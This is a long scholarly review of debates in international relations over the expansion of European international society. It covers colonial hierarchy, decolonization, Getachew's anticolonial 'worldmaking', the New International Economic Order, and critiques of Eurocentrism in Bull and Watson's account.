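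The Correlates of War rule is reasonable for listing members of the European diplomatic system. Using that list to study how states in general behave is a mistake, because the British and French foreign ministries in effect chose the sample. *States and their International Relations Since 1816* (2020), which introduced the larger dataset, describes this bias as central to quantitative work on international relations.

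European prejudice does not explain all of the difference. Sixteen of the 120 states that the second version adds are German, such as Waldeck and the two principalities of Reuss. The Correlates of War list omits them because they were small.

Butcher and Griffiths (2025) report in *Before Colonization* that there were more states in 1825 than the 193 to 196 that exist today. Colonization then destroyed them on a large scale. Two lists of states, one longer than the other, converge around the First World War, by which time most of the states found only on the longer list were gone. Asante, Benin, Zululand and many smaller kingdoms lost their independence.

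The starting date somewhat exaggerates the fall in the number of states in at least one region. The reviewer points out that an earlier start would show the number in South Asia rising sharply during the eighteenth century, as the Mughal Empire lost control of its provinces. Some of the states that Britain later absorbed were therefore only a few generations old.

The end of a state is also hard to date. The codebook gives 1818 as the last year of Jaisalmer, a desert kingdom in Rajasthan, because its ruler accepted British protection that year. But his family kept governing Jaisalmer until after India became independent. The dataset therefore records a move from independence to dominion on Watson's spectrum as the end of a state, much as it would record an annexation.

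How these states were governed matters to the argument as much as their number. Butcher and Griffiths find that most of them governed through vassals with a great deal of autonomy. On the Sumatran coast, for example, dozens of "pepper-rajas" grew rich enough from the spice trade to become nearly independent of the sultan of Aceh. Borders were often unclear and sovereignty overlapped. Butcher and Griffiths compare such states to bull's-eyes, since a ruler's authority faded with distance from the centre, and contrast them with the "billiard balls" of modern Europe. East Asia was an exception to this pattern.

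The larger count is a problem for both sides. It shows that Europe and the Americas did not contain the world's only states, but also that in 1820 much of the world was neither in Bull's society nor under European rule. Hierarchy was common there, but the people at the top were usually Asian or African.

### How much of the world was under colonial rule?

By 1914 this had changed. In 1913 the Western empires' possessions outside their home territories covered about 48 per cent of the world's land and contained about 31 per cent of its people. These figures are a generous measure of colonial rule because they include Russian Asia and self-governing dominions such as Canada. Without Russian Asia, the share of land is closer to two-fifths.

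Other figures are higher because they measure something else. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *Engineer Empires (From 1800 Onward)*, find that Europe ruled 64 per cent of the world's dry land at the peak in 1925, but their figure includes Europe itself and the whole Soviet Union. The Irish Times' *The end of empire* gives 85 per cent for 1900, which is plausible only if it includes long-independent former colonies such as the United States and Brazil.

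The colonial share of Africa's land rose from 10.8 per cent in 1876 to 90.4 per cent in 1900, according to a table from the geographer Alexander Supan that India's ocean information centre, INCOIS, reproduces in *Colonial expansion 1876*. In Asia it rose only from 51.5 to 56.6 per cent over the same years. The claim that most of the world lived under European hierarchy therefore needs a date, since it is much weaker for Africa in 1870 than in 1910.

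### Can both descriptions be true?

A defender of Bull can accept all these figures and argue that recognized states lived in anarchy with one another and in hierarchy with everyone else. On this view, Bull described relations among recognized states, while his critics describe the wider order that also included everyone else.

The wider order was anarchic in the sense that nobody stood above Britain, France and Germany. The world had several imperial hierarchies side by side, and none of them included all the others. A French governor in Dakar could not give orders to a British one in Lagos. Making hierarchy the core concept of the field, as Hobson wants, would obscure this and make it difficult to explain why the empires worried so much about one another.

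The reply is less accurate about equality, because recognized states were ranked too. Watson thought that the victors at Westphalia, Vienna and Versailles had to a considerable extent imposed the rules of European society on everyone else. Members still differed from outsiders, because small European states mostly kept control of their domestic affairs, while an Indian prince did not.

A more serious difficulty is that the two levels depended on each other, as they did at the Berlin Conference. After forcing China to open its ports in 1842, Britain obtained a "most-favoured-nation" clause, which entitled it to any privilege China later gave another country. The United States and France got the same clause in their treaties of 1844, so whenever one Western government won a concession from China, the others received it as well. The clause kept the Western powers equal with one another in their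 privileges over China. If one of them had been able to command the rest, it would not have needed to share. Rivalry among powers with no common superior was one reason each wanted privileges elsewhere, and wanted the same ones as its rivals.

The choice between the two descriptions also depends on whether one counts governments or people. In 1913 most recognized governments could deal with most of the others as legal equals. But nearly a third of the world's people lived in the possessions of Western empires, and roughly another quarter lived in China, where foreigners still had their own courts. More than half of humanity was therefore in a subordinate position, which is a good reason not to call the whole order anarchical without further explanation.

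Some scholars prefer not to choose a single label. *Anarchy and IR Theory* recalls that Barry Buzan and Richard Little blamed the field's lack of influence elsewhere on its "anarchophilia", or attachment to the idea of anarchy. *After Anarchy?* (2025), a post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, notes that some critics of anarchy still assume that the field needs one founding concept and only want a different one. For the history of empire, it is more useful to ask what a particular government could make another do. Britain could make the ruler of Hyderabad accept its decisions, could stop China from raising its tariff, and had to bargain with France.

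## Did the Third World's revolt complete the expansion or challenge it?

Most of the colonial hierarchies of 1913 had ended by the end of 1975, after Portugal gave up its African colonies. If the former colonies simply became equal members of the society that Bull and Watson described, decolonization completed the expansion. In *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019), the political theorist Adom Getachew argues that many anticolonial leaders thought membership would not be enough and set out to change the order they were joining.

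Bull's own account has elements of both readings. He gave it in "The Revolt against the West", a chapter of the 1984 volume that Bell and Thatcher reprint in full. He thought Western dominance had peaked around 1900, when eight powers sent a joint army to China against the Boxers, who were attacking foreigners and Christians. China's empress dowager appealed to the Japanese emperor for Asian unity, but Japan sent troops to fight beside the Western armies. Bull took the expedition as evidence of how united the Western powers still were, and the Japanese contingent as a sign that the system was already changing.

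### Five struggles

States that had kept their formal independence struggled for equal sovereignty. The Ottoman government abolished the capitulations in 1914, and the Allies restored them in the peace treaty of 1920. Turkish nationalists rejected that treaty, won a war against Greece and negotiated a new treaty at Lausanne in 1923 that ended foreign jurisdiction. In the Persian Gulf, similar privileges lasted until Britain withdrew in 1971.

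Colonies struggled for political independence, mostly after 1945. Bull dated the end of classic European colonialism to the collapse of Portugal's empire. In April 1974 army officers who wanted to stop three colonial wars in Africa overthrew the dictatorship in Lisbon, and Angola became independent in November 1975.

Much of this struggle took place at the United Nations. The Charter of 1945 treated self-determination only as a principle, and it required most colonial powers to report on economic and social conditions in their territories but not on political ones. Seventeen states joined the UN in 1960, sixteen of them African. That December, 43 African and Asian governments proposed a declaration giving all peoples a right to self-determination, and the General Assembly adopted it by 89 votes to none. Nine members abstained, including Britain, France, Portugal and the United States. Portugal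 maintained that it had no colonies, only overseas provinces, but the next day the Assembly ruled that it had to report on them.

Bull's third theme was the struggle for racial equality. He thought the decisive changes came after 1945, and he included among them the conference at Bandung, Indonesia, in April 1955. Twenty-nine Asian and African governments took part. President Sukarno of Indonesia told them it was the first intercontinental conference of coloured peoples in history. Their ten principles included the equality of all races and nations, but also respect for sovereignty, territorial integrity and the UN Charter. The delegates disagreed about what counted as colonialism. Ceylon's prime minister, John Kotelawala, asked why Soviet control of eastern Europe did not, and the conference settled on condemning colonialism "in all its manifestations".

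The struggle for economic justice became prominent in the 1960s, though Bull traced it back to Latin American doctrines of the late nineteenth century against foreign intervention on behalf of investors and creditors. In 1964 developing countries formed a bloc, the Group of 77, at the first UN conference on trade and development. On 1 May 1974 the General Assembly adopted their Declaration on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order. Bull noticed that governments in the 1960s had talked about a partnership in which rich and poor would both gain, but after the oil crisis of 1973–74 they argued about how to divide the world's product.

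Finally, non-Western peoples struggled for cultural liberation, meaning freedom from the West's intellectual authority. Bull's examples were Islamic fundamentalism, Hindu and Sikh traditionalism in India, and ethnic consciousness in Africa. He gave no dates for these, but the Iranian revolution of 1979, which replaced a monarch close to the United States with a government under clerical authority, fits his description well.

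### Why the revolt succeeded

Bull gave five reasons for the revolt's success. People in the colonies stopped seeing Western rule as a fact of nature, and their leaders took control of states and used them to build nations and find allies. Western governments became less willing to make the sacrifices needed to maintain their dominance. The Soviet Union became a centre of power outside the West. Divisions among the major powers gave weaker governments more freedom to act. The new states used their majority at the UN to change the legal and moral climate.

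Bull accepted that some handovers in Africa and the Pacific were cooperative, but he thought they became possible only after defeats in places such as Indonesia, Indochina and Algeria had broken the colonial powers' will. He rejected two accounts in which those powers had planned decolonization. Defenders of the Commonwealth said that the British Empire had always been a preparation for self-government, while some radical critics said that the powers had deliberately exchanged direct rule for indirect control.

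The Suez crisis of 1956 illustrates his point about divisions among the powers. Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after it nationalized the canal. The United States refused to support the falling pound until British troops left, and the Soviet Union threatened to intervene. Egypt lost the fighting but kept the canal. The powers were too divided to reach an agreement like the partitions of Poland.

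Bull was less convincing on the law. He described a 1965 General Assembly resolution as recognizing a right to use force in wars of national liberation, but it recognized only the "legitimacy of the struggle" and invited states to give material and moral help. The Assembly did not explicitly endorse armed struggle until the 1970s.

### Western principles, at first

Bull thought that the leaders of the first four struggles appealed to ideas that were at least partly Western, such as the sovereign equality of states, national self-determination and the equal rights of individuals. They had little choice, because they were petitioning governments that still held power and had to quote documents those governments respected. As they grew stronger, they could interpret these ideas differently or set them aside. The cultural struggle made him wonder whether a revolt begun in the name of Western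 values was turning against them.

He qualified this heavily. The ideas may not have been exclusively Western, and Western governments had often ignored them. For some peoples after 1945, "the West" meant the French and Dutch armies that tried to restore colonial rule, or the South African government.

The Iranian case gives his worry some support, but less than it might seem. In November 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and held its staff for 444 days, with the new government's approval. This was an attack on diplomatic immunity, one of the oldest rules of international society. The following month the Security Council, whose members included Bangladesh, Gabon, Jamaica, Kuwait, Nigeria and Zambia, unanimously called on Iran to release them. Those six governments had little reason to defend American influence in Iran, but diplomatic immunity protected their own embassies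 too.

### Order and justice

Bull explained why such demands were hard to meet in a 1971 essay, "Order vs Justice in International Society". He used "order" for a pattern of relations that sustains the elementary goals of coexistence, which include limits on violence, the keeping of promises and respect for each state's jurisdiction. He then separated demands for justice according to whom they were meant to benefit:

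- Interstate or international justice gives equal rights to states and nations. Governments could often accept it, since their coexistence already rested on equal rights.
- Human justice gives rights to individuals. Bull thought it potentially subversive, because a government that upholds the rights of another state's citizens is interfering in that state's jurisdiction.
- Cosmopolitan justice serves the good of humanity as a whole. It might require governments to set their immigration policies in the general interest, for example, and he saw no sign that they would.

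The moral purpose of foreign aid is to help poor people, but donors give the money to governments, which decide who gets it. A donor that insisted on choosing the recipients would override the sovereignty that the new states had just won.

Bull also thought that the institutions that keep order violate ordinary ideas of justice even when they work properly. International law had traditionally accepted treaties signed under threat and the results of successful aggression. The great powers' management of their own regions denied smaller states some of their rights.

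In his view, demands for justice threatened order mainly when states disagreed about what justice required. Britain consented to India's independence in 1947, so it did not endanger the society of states. India's seizure of the Portuguese colony of Goa in 1961 was an open breach of the peace, but Krishna Menon, India's defence minister, defended it as a response to Portugal's aggression in conquering Goa in 1510.

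Bull concluded that order was prior to justice in the sense that no kind of justice is possible without some order, but he did not think governments should always prefer order. He thought that a strong order could survive violence in a just cause, and that nuclear deterrence between the superpowers had made wars of national liberation safer for everyone else. He favoured outside pressure on South Africa, whose defenders complained that the world tolerated other oppressive governments. Hoffmann (1986), in *Hedley Bull and his contribution to international relations*, quotes an essay in which Bull replied that white supremacism was the only abuse that nearly all states had agreed to reject.

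### Did Bull change his mind?

In 1977 Bull listed the revolt against Western dominance among the things that had weakened international society. In his Hagey Lectures on justice, given at the University of Waterloo in October 1983, he argued that international order needed justice for the Third World in the long run. Most of the world's people lived in the states demanding justice, and an order they thought unjust would not last.

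He also went further on sovereignty, arguing that a state's rights come from the rules of international society and are limited by them, so no government can claim them unconditionally. He argued that states should act as local agents of a common good of the whole world. In the 1971 essay he had called such ideas inchoate and of slight practical importance.

Wheeler and Dunne, in *Hedley Bull's pluralism of the intellect and solidarism of the will*, take this as a sign that Bull was becoming more aware of the limits of his theory. Humphreys doubts that there was a break, because Bull's 1977 book already had room for a wider view and he had chosen to focus on states. There is good evidence for continuity in economic matters, since Linklater points out that Bull was already calling in 1977 for more wealth and power to be transferred from North to South. The conditional view of sovereignty looks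 like a larger change, though Bull remained wary of letting individual governments enforce it by intervening.

The conditional view was also awkward for the new states. They had recently escaped a system in which outsiders decided whether they were fit to govern themselves, and Bull was now saying that international society could limit a government's rights. In *Human Rights and International Relations* (1986), his protégé Vincent looked for common ground by proposing to start with the right not to starve, which he thought governments of every kind could accept. He opposed using human rights to justify military intervention.

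Bull meant to write a companion to *The Expansion of International Society* called *The Revolt against the West*, but he died in 1985. Watson recalled that it would have shown Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania rejecting Western political, economic and cultural standards while keeping the general structure of the society of states.

### Getachew's worldmakers

In Getachew's account, the colonies were already part of an international order, on unequal and racially defined terms, rather than outsiders waiting for admission. Independence would remove the foreign governor without necessarily changing those terms. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana made this argument in *Neo-Colonialism* (1965), writing that a state could have all the outward signs of sovereignty while outsiders directed its economy and politics.

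Getachew follows a group of Black Atlantic thinkers and politicians, including Nkrumah, Nnamdi Azikiwe of Nigeria, Julius Nyerere of Tanzania, and Eric Williams and Michael Manley from the Caribbean. They wanted national independence but thought it would be safe only in a world where no state could dominate another. She calls their efforts to build that world "worldmaking".

On her reading, the 1960 declaration was part of this work. Woodrow Wilson had talked of self-determination in 1918 without meaning it for most colonies, and the peacemakers of 1919 chose mandates instead. African and Asian governments turned self-determination into a right of every colonized people. The vote supports her reading, since the main colonial powers abstained. But these governments also confined the right to the borders that Europeans had drawn. The same declaration condemned any attempt to break up a country's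 territory, and when Biafra tried to secede from Nigeria in 1967, only five governments recognized it and most African leaders sided with Nigeria.

### Federations

Nkrumah and Williams thought that small states exporting one or two crops to their former rulers could not be truly independent. They took the United States as a model, because its thirteen former colonies had joined together partly to resist European pressure. Ghana's constitution of 1960 gave its parliament the power to surrender "the whole or any part of the sovereignty of Ghana" to a union of African states, and Guinea and Mali adopted similar provisions. These provisions are hard to reconcile with the view that new states simply embraced sovereignty.

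Most of these plans failed quickly. Ghana, Guinea and Mali announced a union, but it never had a common government and had lapsed by 1963. That June the leaders of Kenya, Uganda and Tanganyika promised to federate within the year but did not. The West Indies Federation, which Britain had helped to set up in 1958, brought together ten Caribbean territories. Williams wanted a strong federal government with the power to tax, but Jamaica feared it would have to pay for the smaller islands. In September 1961, 54 per cent of Jamaican voters chose to leave, and the federation dissolved the next year. The union of Tanganyika and Zanzibar in 1964, which created Tanzania, has survived.

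Western governments did not need to defeat these projects. Azikiwe and Nyerere, who are also among Getachew's worldmakers, opposed Nkrumah's plan for a single African government, and Jamaicans rejected federation in a free referendum. Bull and Watson's claim that new states would defend sovereignty even when they had alternatives holds up fairly well, though not for every government. Jamaican voters were also choosing between two forms of independence, not between sovereignty and empire.

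### The New International Economic Order

Getachew reads the economic programme of 1974 as a second attempt to end dependence, this time by changing the rules of trade. The Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch had argued that the prices of raw materials tended to fall relative to those of manufactured goods, so a country that exported cocoa or copper had to sell more and more to buy the same tractor. Manley and Nyerere compared such countries to the workers and farmers within a national economy. Welfare states had raised the incomes of these groups, and the two men wanted similar protection for poor countries.

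The programme called for stable and fairer commodity prices, easier access to rich countries' markets, transfers of technology, control over multinational companies, and a larger say in the IMF. It also affirmed each state's full sovereignty over its natural resources, including the right to nationalize them. The Assembly adopted the declaration without a vote, although the United States and others stated reservations. In December 1974 it passed a Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States by 120 votes to six, with ten abstentions. The United States, Britain and West Germany voted against the Charter, objecting especially to letting a state settle compensation for nationalized companies under its own law.

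General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind members, and rich governments mostly waited. UN officials had proposed a $6 billion fund to steady commodity prices. In 1980 governments agreed on a fund of about $750 million, which did not start work until 1989. The oil exporters had shown in 1973 that producers could raise prices together, but their success damaged the coalition because poor countries without oil had to borrow to buy it. Interest rates then rose sharply, and in August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not service its debts. Dozens of governments turned to the IMF, which lent on condition that they cut spending and opened their economies.

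One part of the programme lasted. In 1979 the members of the GATT, the world trade agreement, made permanent a rule that let rich countries charge lower tariffs on goods from poor ones without asking for the same in return. But the rich countries decided which goods qualified and could withdraw the preferences.

### A revolt measured by the West

The historian Geoffrey Barraclough had used the phrase "revolt against the West" for a chapter of a 1964 book, before Bull wrote his essay. Hall's *The revolt against the west* reconstructs the wide debate about decolonization among British scholars of the period, whom others had thought indifferent to it. Wight was alarmed, and in 1956 he likened the states that had met at Bandung to the Axis powers of the 1930s, finding the same resentment and self-pity in both. Bull was much calmer. He considered self-determination a natural development and mocked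 the Commonwealth as a way for the British to avoid feeling defeated. But he worried about what the new governments might do to shared rules, and he relied on the sovereign state to let very different societies coexist.

This context makes Bull look sympathetic to the Third World compared with his colleagues, but it also shows that he was answering a British question about what the loss of empire would mean for international order. Hall (2012), in *Taming the Anarchical Society*, is harsher about the larger theory and thinks it no longer stands up to scrutiny.

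The word "revolt" also describes Asians and Africans by what they opposed and makes the West the standard for judging what they wanted. It does not fit cases such as Korea, which won its freedom from Japan in 1945, or Bangladesh, which fought its war of independence against Pakistan in 1971. Watson urged Bull to include the communist states that had broken with Moscow, but both men felt they knew too little about them.

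Reviewing a 2017 volume that revisited Bull and Watson's book, Akami argues in *Reading Room* that the values Bull saw as binding international society should be freed from "the cage of the 'West'". She writes that calling these values Western turns away outsiders who share them, hides the people inside the West who attack them, and helps rulers who use anti-Western slogans to excuse violence and rights abuses. The drafting of human rights law supports her argument. Both UN human rights covenants of 1966 open with the right of peoples to self-determination, an article that African, Asian and Latin American governments pressed for and Britain and France opposed.

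### Legal equality and economic dependence

Jamaica became independent in 1962 and had the same vote in the General Assembly as Britain. In 1974 Manley, then prime minister, imposed a new levy on the North American companies that mined the island's bauxite, the ore for aluminium, and helped found an association of bauxite producers. The government's revenue from the mines increased several times. The companies then shifted production to other countries. By 1977 Jamaica was borrowing from the IMF on terms that Manley had campaigned against, and he lost the 1980 election.

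The expansion account explains the first half of this story. Jamaica could tax foreign companies without fear of a naval blockade like the one Venezuela faced in 1902. Legal equality protected new states from conquest and gave them control over resources that foreigners had owned. This helps explain why so many leaders would not give up legal equality for a federation.

Getachew's account explains the second half better. Jamaica's sovereignty did not extend to the companies' decisions about where to mine or to the IMF, where votes depend largely on the size of a country's economy. The leaders she studies had predicted that legal equality would not stop others from dominating their economies. Watson came to a similar view in *The Limits of Independence* (1997), describing a core of developed states surrounded by many weak ones, although he saw more benefit in the arrangement than she does.

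The two readings differ less over the economic order than over the federations. Nkrumah wanted states to give up sovereignty to escape dependence, whereas the governments of 1974 wanted more sovereignty, including the right to seize foreign property on their own terms. Those governments were using sovereignty, one of the central rules of Bull's international society, to change its economic rules.

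Neither account explains why some states escaped dependence and others did not. South Korea was about as poor as Ghana in 1960 and also relied heavily on an outside power. With substantial American aid, extensive land reform and a government that could discipline its own companies, it grew rich under the trade rules that the Group of 77 wanted to replace. Its growth is evidence against the stronger claim that the international order kept every former colony poor.

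But the order did leave some governments with less control than their legal status implied. In January 1994 thirteen African states halved the value of their shared currency, the CFA franc, against the French franc. All were members of the United Nations, and their ministers signed the decision in Dakar. But France guaranteed the currency, which had been created under French colonial rule, and France and the IMF had made further lending depend on a devaluation that several of the African presidents had resisted for years.

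## Is the expansion account Eurocentric, and what have newer histories put in its place?

Getachew disagreed with Bull and Watson about the last stage of their story. A broader objection is that the whole story is Eurocentric, and over the past two decades scholars have written several alternatives.

Critics use the word for at least three faults:

- A history can look only at Europe and leave other regions out.
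- It can credit Europeans alone with causing change, so that everyone else merely reacts.
- It can judge other peoples by European norms, as if they should all have been trying to become like Europe.

A history can have one of these faults without the others. A book might condemn the cruelty of British rule in India and still treat Indians only as victims. Hobson and Sajed (2017), in *Navigating beyond the Eurofetishist Frontier of Critical IR Theory*, find this fault among critics of empire, who exaggerate Western power while attacking it.

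The 1984 volume covers other regions, with chapters on the Ottoman Empire, China, Japan and Africa. The more serious charge, which some members of the English School now accept, is that the account gives non-Europeans too small a role in causing the expansion. Costa Buranelli and Taeuber (2021), in *The English School and Global IR*, report a complaint by three colleagues that non-Europeans usually appear in the school's histories as passive or at best reactive, trying to join a society that others had shaped. Yet non-Europeans sometimes made the rules. After European warships blockaded Venezuela in 1902, the Argentine foreign minister, Luis María Drago, proposed that no state should use force to collect another state's public debt. The Hague Peace Conference of 1907 adopted a weaker version, which allowed force only if the debtor refused arbitration or ignored its result.

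### The reply that the record is Eurocentric

Bull and Watson expected the charge of Eurocentrism. In a passage quoted in Little's *Reassessing 'The Expansion of International Society'* (2016), they say it is "the historical record itself that can be called Eurocentric", not their perspective. This is a good answer to the objection that they gave Europe too many pages. If European governments conquered or coerced most of the others, a history of how the world became one system has to spend a lot of time on Europe.

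The reply that European states did end up in control is weaker on causes, because it does not show whose actions brought this about. It also does not answer the charge that the account judges others by European norms. Britain's ability to force a treaty on China in 1842 did not make British institutions the right standard for judging Chinese ones.

Bull also gave a different defence in a lecture quoted by Kuru (2015) in *Historicising Eurocentrism and anti-Eurocentrism in IR*. He said that scholars may legitimately choose which parts of the past to study by what matters to them now, and added, "God forbid that we should turn away from Eurocentric international and imperial history". This is an honest position, but in taking it Bull concedes that perspective partly shaped the account.

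Kuru distinguishes three kinds of Eurocentrism. The historical kind developed alongside Europe's real dominance in the nineteenth century. The ideological kind is the continued assertion of Europe's centrality after that dominance ended. The residual kind is found in scholars who have not updated their views. Bull and Watson's reply can excuse only the historical kind.

### The myth of 1648

The political scientist Turan Kayaoglu criticised the account's usual starting point, 1648, in a 2010 article on "Westphalian Eurocentrism". In the conventional story, European states solved the problem of anarchy that year by agreeing to respect one another's sovereignty, while everyone else stayed in anarchy until Europe admitted them to its international society. Kayaoglu argues that nineteenth-century international lawyers used this story to separate European states from the rest, and that scholars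 of international relations later adopted it. Keene also thinks the idea of the states-system dates from well after 1648, but he traces it to conservative historians.

The best evidence against treating the Peace of Westphalia as the origin of non-intervention is in the treaties themselves. They tied the rights of the churches in much of the Holy Roman Empire to the situation on 1 January 1624, so a prince who converted could no longer make his subjects follow him. They also obliged the parties, including France and Sweden, to defend the settlement against anyone who broke it, by force if necessary, which allowed foreign rulers to enforce the empire's constitution.

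Mark Pearcey argues that this myth led scholars to accept the expansion narrative uncritically, and his book studies the Indigenous peoples it leaves out. Ataka, Shibasaki and Yamashita, in *The Constraints of Change*, think the myth also limits ideas about the future, because people who believe that modern politics began with sovereign states find it hard to imagine politics organised differently.

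Bull and Watson are less open to this criticism than the textbooks, because they began their story in the late fifteenth century and described the earlier growth of Latin Christendom. Another limitation is that Kayaoglu's article rejects a false starting point without explaining how sovereign states came to cover the world, so the other histories have to explain it.

### A power gap in the nineteenth century

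In *The Global Transformation*, Buzan and Lawson (2015) date the break to the "long nineteenth century", from 1776 to 1914, and attribute it mainly to industrialization, the growth of rational states (governments run by professional bureaucracies) and ideologies of progress. These changes reinforced one another and, as a review of the book notes, happened within an unusually short time. They created a large power gap between societies that had access to them and those that did not.

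The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that China and India together produced about 57 per cent of the world's manufactures in 1750 and about 8 per cent in 1900. Much of this fall in share came from far higher factory output elsewhere, but India's textile exports also collapsed under competition from machine-made British cloth.

Buzan and Lawson agree with Bull about when the world became a single political system, but they trace the spread of new sources of power, where Bull and Watson traced the spread of diplomatic and legal institutions. This explains why an Asian empire could keep the same institutions for a century and find that Europeans no longer treated it as an equal. It also explains Japan's rise without assuming that Europeans were rewarding good conduct, since Japan acquired the new sources of power early.

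Industrialization did not come from Europe alone, although an account built on it could easily give Europe sole credit for the change. Early British mills were trying to match cloth that Indian weavers had exported for centuries, and by the early nineteenth century they were spinning cotton that enslaved people had grown in the American South.

The political scientists Paul Musgrave and Daniel Nexon raised a good question in the title of their reply to an earlier article by Buzan and Lawson, "Singularity or Aberration?" China again produces close to a third of the world's manufactures, roughly the share Bairoch gave it in 1750. If the power gap is closing, the nineteenth century may look more like an unusual period in a longer history than the beginning of modern international relations. Even so, the gap lasted long enough to leave the borders and legal rules that states still use.

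### Weak Europeans in the Indian Ocean

According to E-IR's *Review* of Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman's book *International Order in Diversity* (2015), contact in the Indian Ocean between 1500 and 1750 reinforced the differences between the main kinds of government there. Portugal ran its forts and ports as part of a sovereign state. The Dutch and English sent companies that could make war and treaties. The Mughals and Ottomans ruled land empires. The region is a counterexample to political scientists' frequent assumption that states in regular contact grow alike because the weaker ones copy the stronger or disappear.

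Phillips and Sharman (2015), in *The stabilization of diversity, 1600–1750*, explain that Europeans could enter the region largely because they wanted control of the sea, which did not threaten empires that cared mainly about land. The companies did better than the Portuguese state in the competition among Europeans.

The two sides also had different ideas about authority that happened to fit together. Mughal emperors were used to granting powers to subordinates, and an English company was used to exercising powers that a monarch had granted it. In 1717 the emperor Farrukhsiyar confirmed the East India Company's right to trade in Bengal without paying customs duties, in return for a small annual payment. Each side could understand the grant in its own terms without treating the other as an equal sovereign.

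In their next chapter, *Reconfiguring diversity in the age of empire, 1750–1900*, Sharman and Phillips deny that Asia then repeated Europe's path to sovereign states 250 years late. The mix of annexed provinces and princely states in British India supports their view. In a later article, they say the chartered companies had succeeded because states were still weak and the companies were better at managing trade and rule across oceans. The companies declined as competition among the powers increased and stronger states built empires themselves. The British Crown took over the East India Company's Indian territories in 1858.

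Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* (2019) argues more broadly that Europeans had no general military superiority before the late eighteenth century. The defeats are on his side:

- The Ming loyalist Zheng Chenggong drove the Dutch out of Taiwan in 1662.
- When the East India Company went to war with the Mughal empire in 1686, it lost. Its envoys had to beg the emperor Aurangzeb's pardon in 1690, and it paid a fine of 150,000 rupees.
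- Omani forces took the Portuguese fort at Mombasa in 1698, after a siege of almost three years.

Europeans were much stronger at sea. From the early sixteenth century the Portuguese made Asian merchants buy passes and seized ships that sailed without them. Spain also conquered Mexico and Peru long before 1750, though Sharman attributes much of this to epidemics and local allies. His argument is strongest for Asia and Africa on land, where Bull and Watson had already largely conceded the point. He adds that Europeans there were often inferiors asking for favours, so the phrase "moral and legal equality" overstates their standing.

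### Asian orders before the West

In *Before the West* (2022), Zarakol makes Asian rulers the main actors. She argues that Chinggis Khan's empire spread an ideal of the ruler as a world conqueror whose authority no priest or noble could limit. In her account, the Timurids of central Asia, the early Ming emperors, the Ottomans, the Safavids of Iran and the Mughals inherited parts of this ideal, competed for the same kind of greatness and so belonged to a common order.

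Royal titles are some of her best evidence. The conqueror Timur was known as "lord of the auspicious conjunction", meaning a ruler whom the planets had marked for world power. Ottoman writers gave the same title to Süleyman in the sixteenth century, and the Mughal emperor Shah Jahan called himself the "second lord of the conjunction" in the seventeenth.

These rulers could also make agreements, although each claimed to be supreme. At Amasya in 1555, the Ottomans and Safavids ended a long war, divided the disputed lands and agreed that Iranian pilgrims could travel safely to Mecca. Bull and Watson thought that a ruler who claimed superiority over everyone would find it hard to accept reciprocal rules. The Amasya peace shows that such a ruler could accept some, at least when he had failed to defeat his rival.

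Zarakol, cited by Burles, also warns that the endpoint a historian has in mind affects which earlier events they include and what those events seem to mean. A history of how sovereign states took over the world will describe Ming China mainly as a place that had not yet joined. *Perpetuating Eurocentrism* finds the same problem in the field's textbooks, which treat the past as leading up to a Western-dominated present and so make that dominance look normal and inevitable.

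Putting Asia at the centre can create a new hierarchy. Tolay (2021), in *Inadvertent reproduction of Eurocentrism in IR*, distinguishes "decentring" Europe from removing the ranking that put it on top. She finds that Turkey's leaders criticized the Eurocentric order but in their migration policy sometimes replaced one centre with another or reversed the hierarchy. Zarakol mostly avoids this, since she does not hold up the conquerors she studies as models. Ming China's place in a shared order is less certain than that of the three Muslim empires, whose courts had a common Persian literary culture and knew one another's titles.

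### "Globalization" instead of "expansion"

The most direct replacement for the 1984 volume came from within the same tradition. In *The Globalization of International Society*, Reus-Smit and Dunne (2017) retell the story with a new set of contributors. Akami lists four changes. They write of globalization instead of expansion, because they think Europeans and non-Europeans shaped international society together from the start. They also drop Bull's distinction between system and society, give imperial violence a place it lacked in 1984, and treat cultures as internally diverse.

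Phillips's chapter has some of the best evidence for their approach. He accepts that Western Europeans led the great increase in worldwide contact from the late fifteenth century, but argues that links across Africa, Europe and Asia had already shaped Europe's society of states. Europeans sailed in search of spices because trade through Egypt and Venice had long supplied them. When Vasco da Gama reached East Africa in 1498, he took on a local pilot to cross to India.

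Burles objects that this approach assumes what it needs to explain. Bull compared order to books on a shelf rather than in a heap on the floor. In Burles's reading, Bull saw the world before the late nineteenth century as the heap, and he and Watson wanted to explain how it became the shelf. Reus-Smit and Dunne say that international society grew up inside a wider "world political system". If that system was already global, they explain the rise of a global order by starting from one.

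He finds the same difficulty in Keene's later proposal to study how actors ranked within a worldwide social system instead of when each state joined. He worries most that a system said to have always existed in some form will look permanent today. Bull, by contrast, saw the global system of states as new and thought that other kinds of world order were possible.

The criticism is fair to the more general statements in the 2017 volume but less so to Phillips, because loose connections can help cause tighter ones without making the explanation circular. After the Spanish founded Manila in 1571, their ships carried American silver across the Pacific to pay for Chinese silk. This trade linked the Americas to Asia without a common political order to govern it. A historian can use it to explain later political unity, provided she says what was missing in 1571 and when it appeared. Reus-Smit and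 Dunne dropped the distinction between system and society, which is one of the tools for describing that change.

Akami doubts that "international society" is the right name for what the 2017 volume describes. A worldwide society of sovereign states has existed for only about half a century, so she suggests that the institutions of global government may be better understood as the work of empires and great powers cooperating to manage the world. These powers then had to justify those institutions in the language of equality. Little, who faulted the 1984 volume for neglecting Europe's empires, also thinks that today's society of states grew out of a society of empires only very recently.

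### Empire by other means

Bartelson takes the imperial argument furthest. In *Becoming International* (2023), he argues that the division of humanity into nation-states developed out of efforts to make sense of empire, and that it continues empire in another form. He rejects the idea that the world was first imperial and then became international, whether the change is dated to Westphalia, Vienna, Paris or Bandung.

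Bartelson draws on about five centuries of writing. In early modern Europe, rulers accused one another of seeking "universal monarchy", or rule over all Christendom. He thinks these ambitions turned into conquest overseas, and that writers then began to separate a system of states in Europe from an arena of empires beyond it. In the nineteenth century, nationalists made the nation-state the model for every people. After 1945, anticolonial leaders, Western lawyers and Western social scientists all accepted the model, so the colonies had little choice but to become nation-states.

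He calls the result "an empire of states". It has no emperor, but he says the belief in anarchy keeps humanity divided, as an emperor would.

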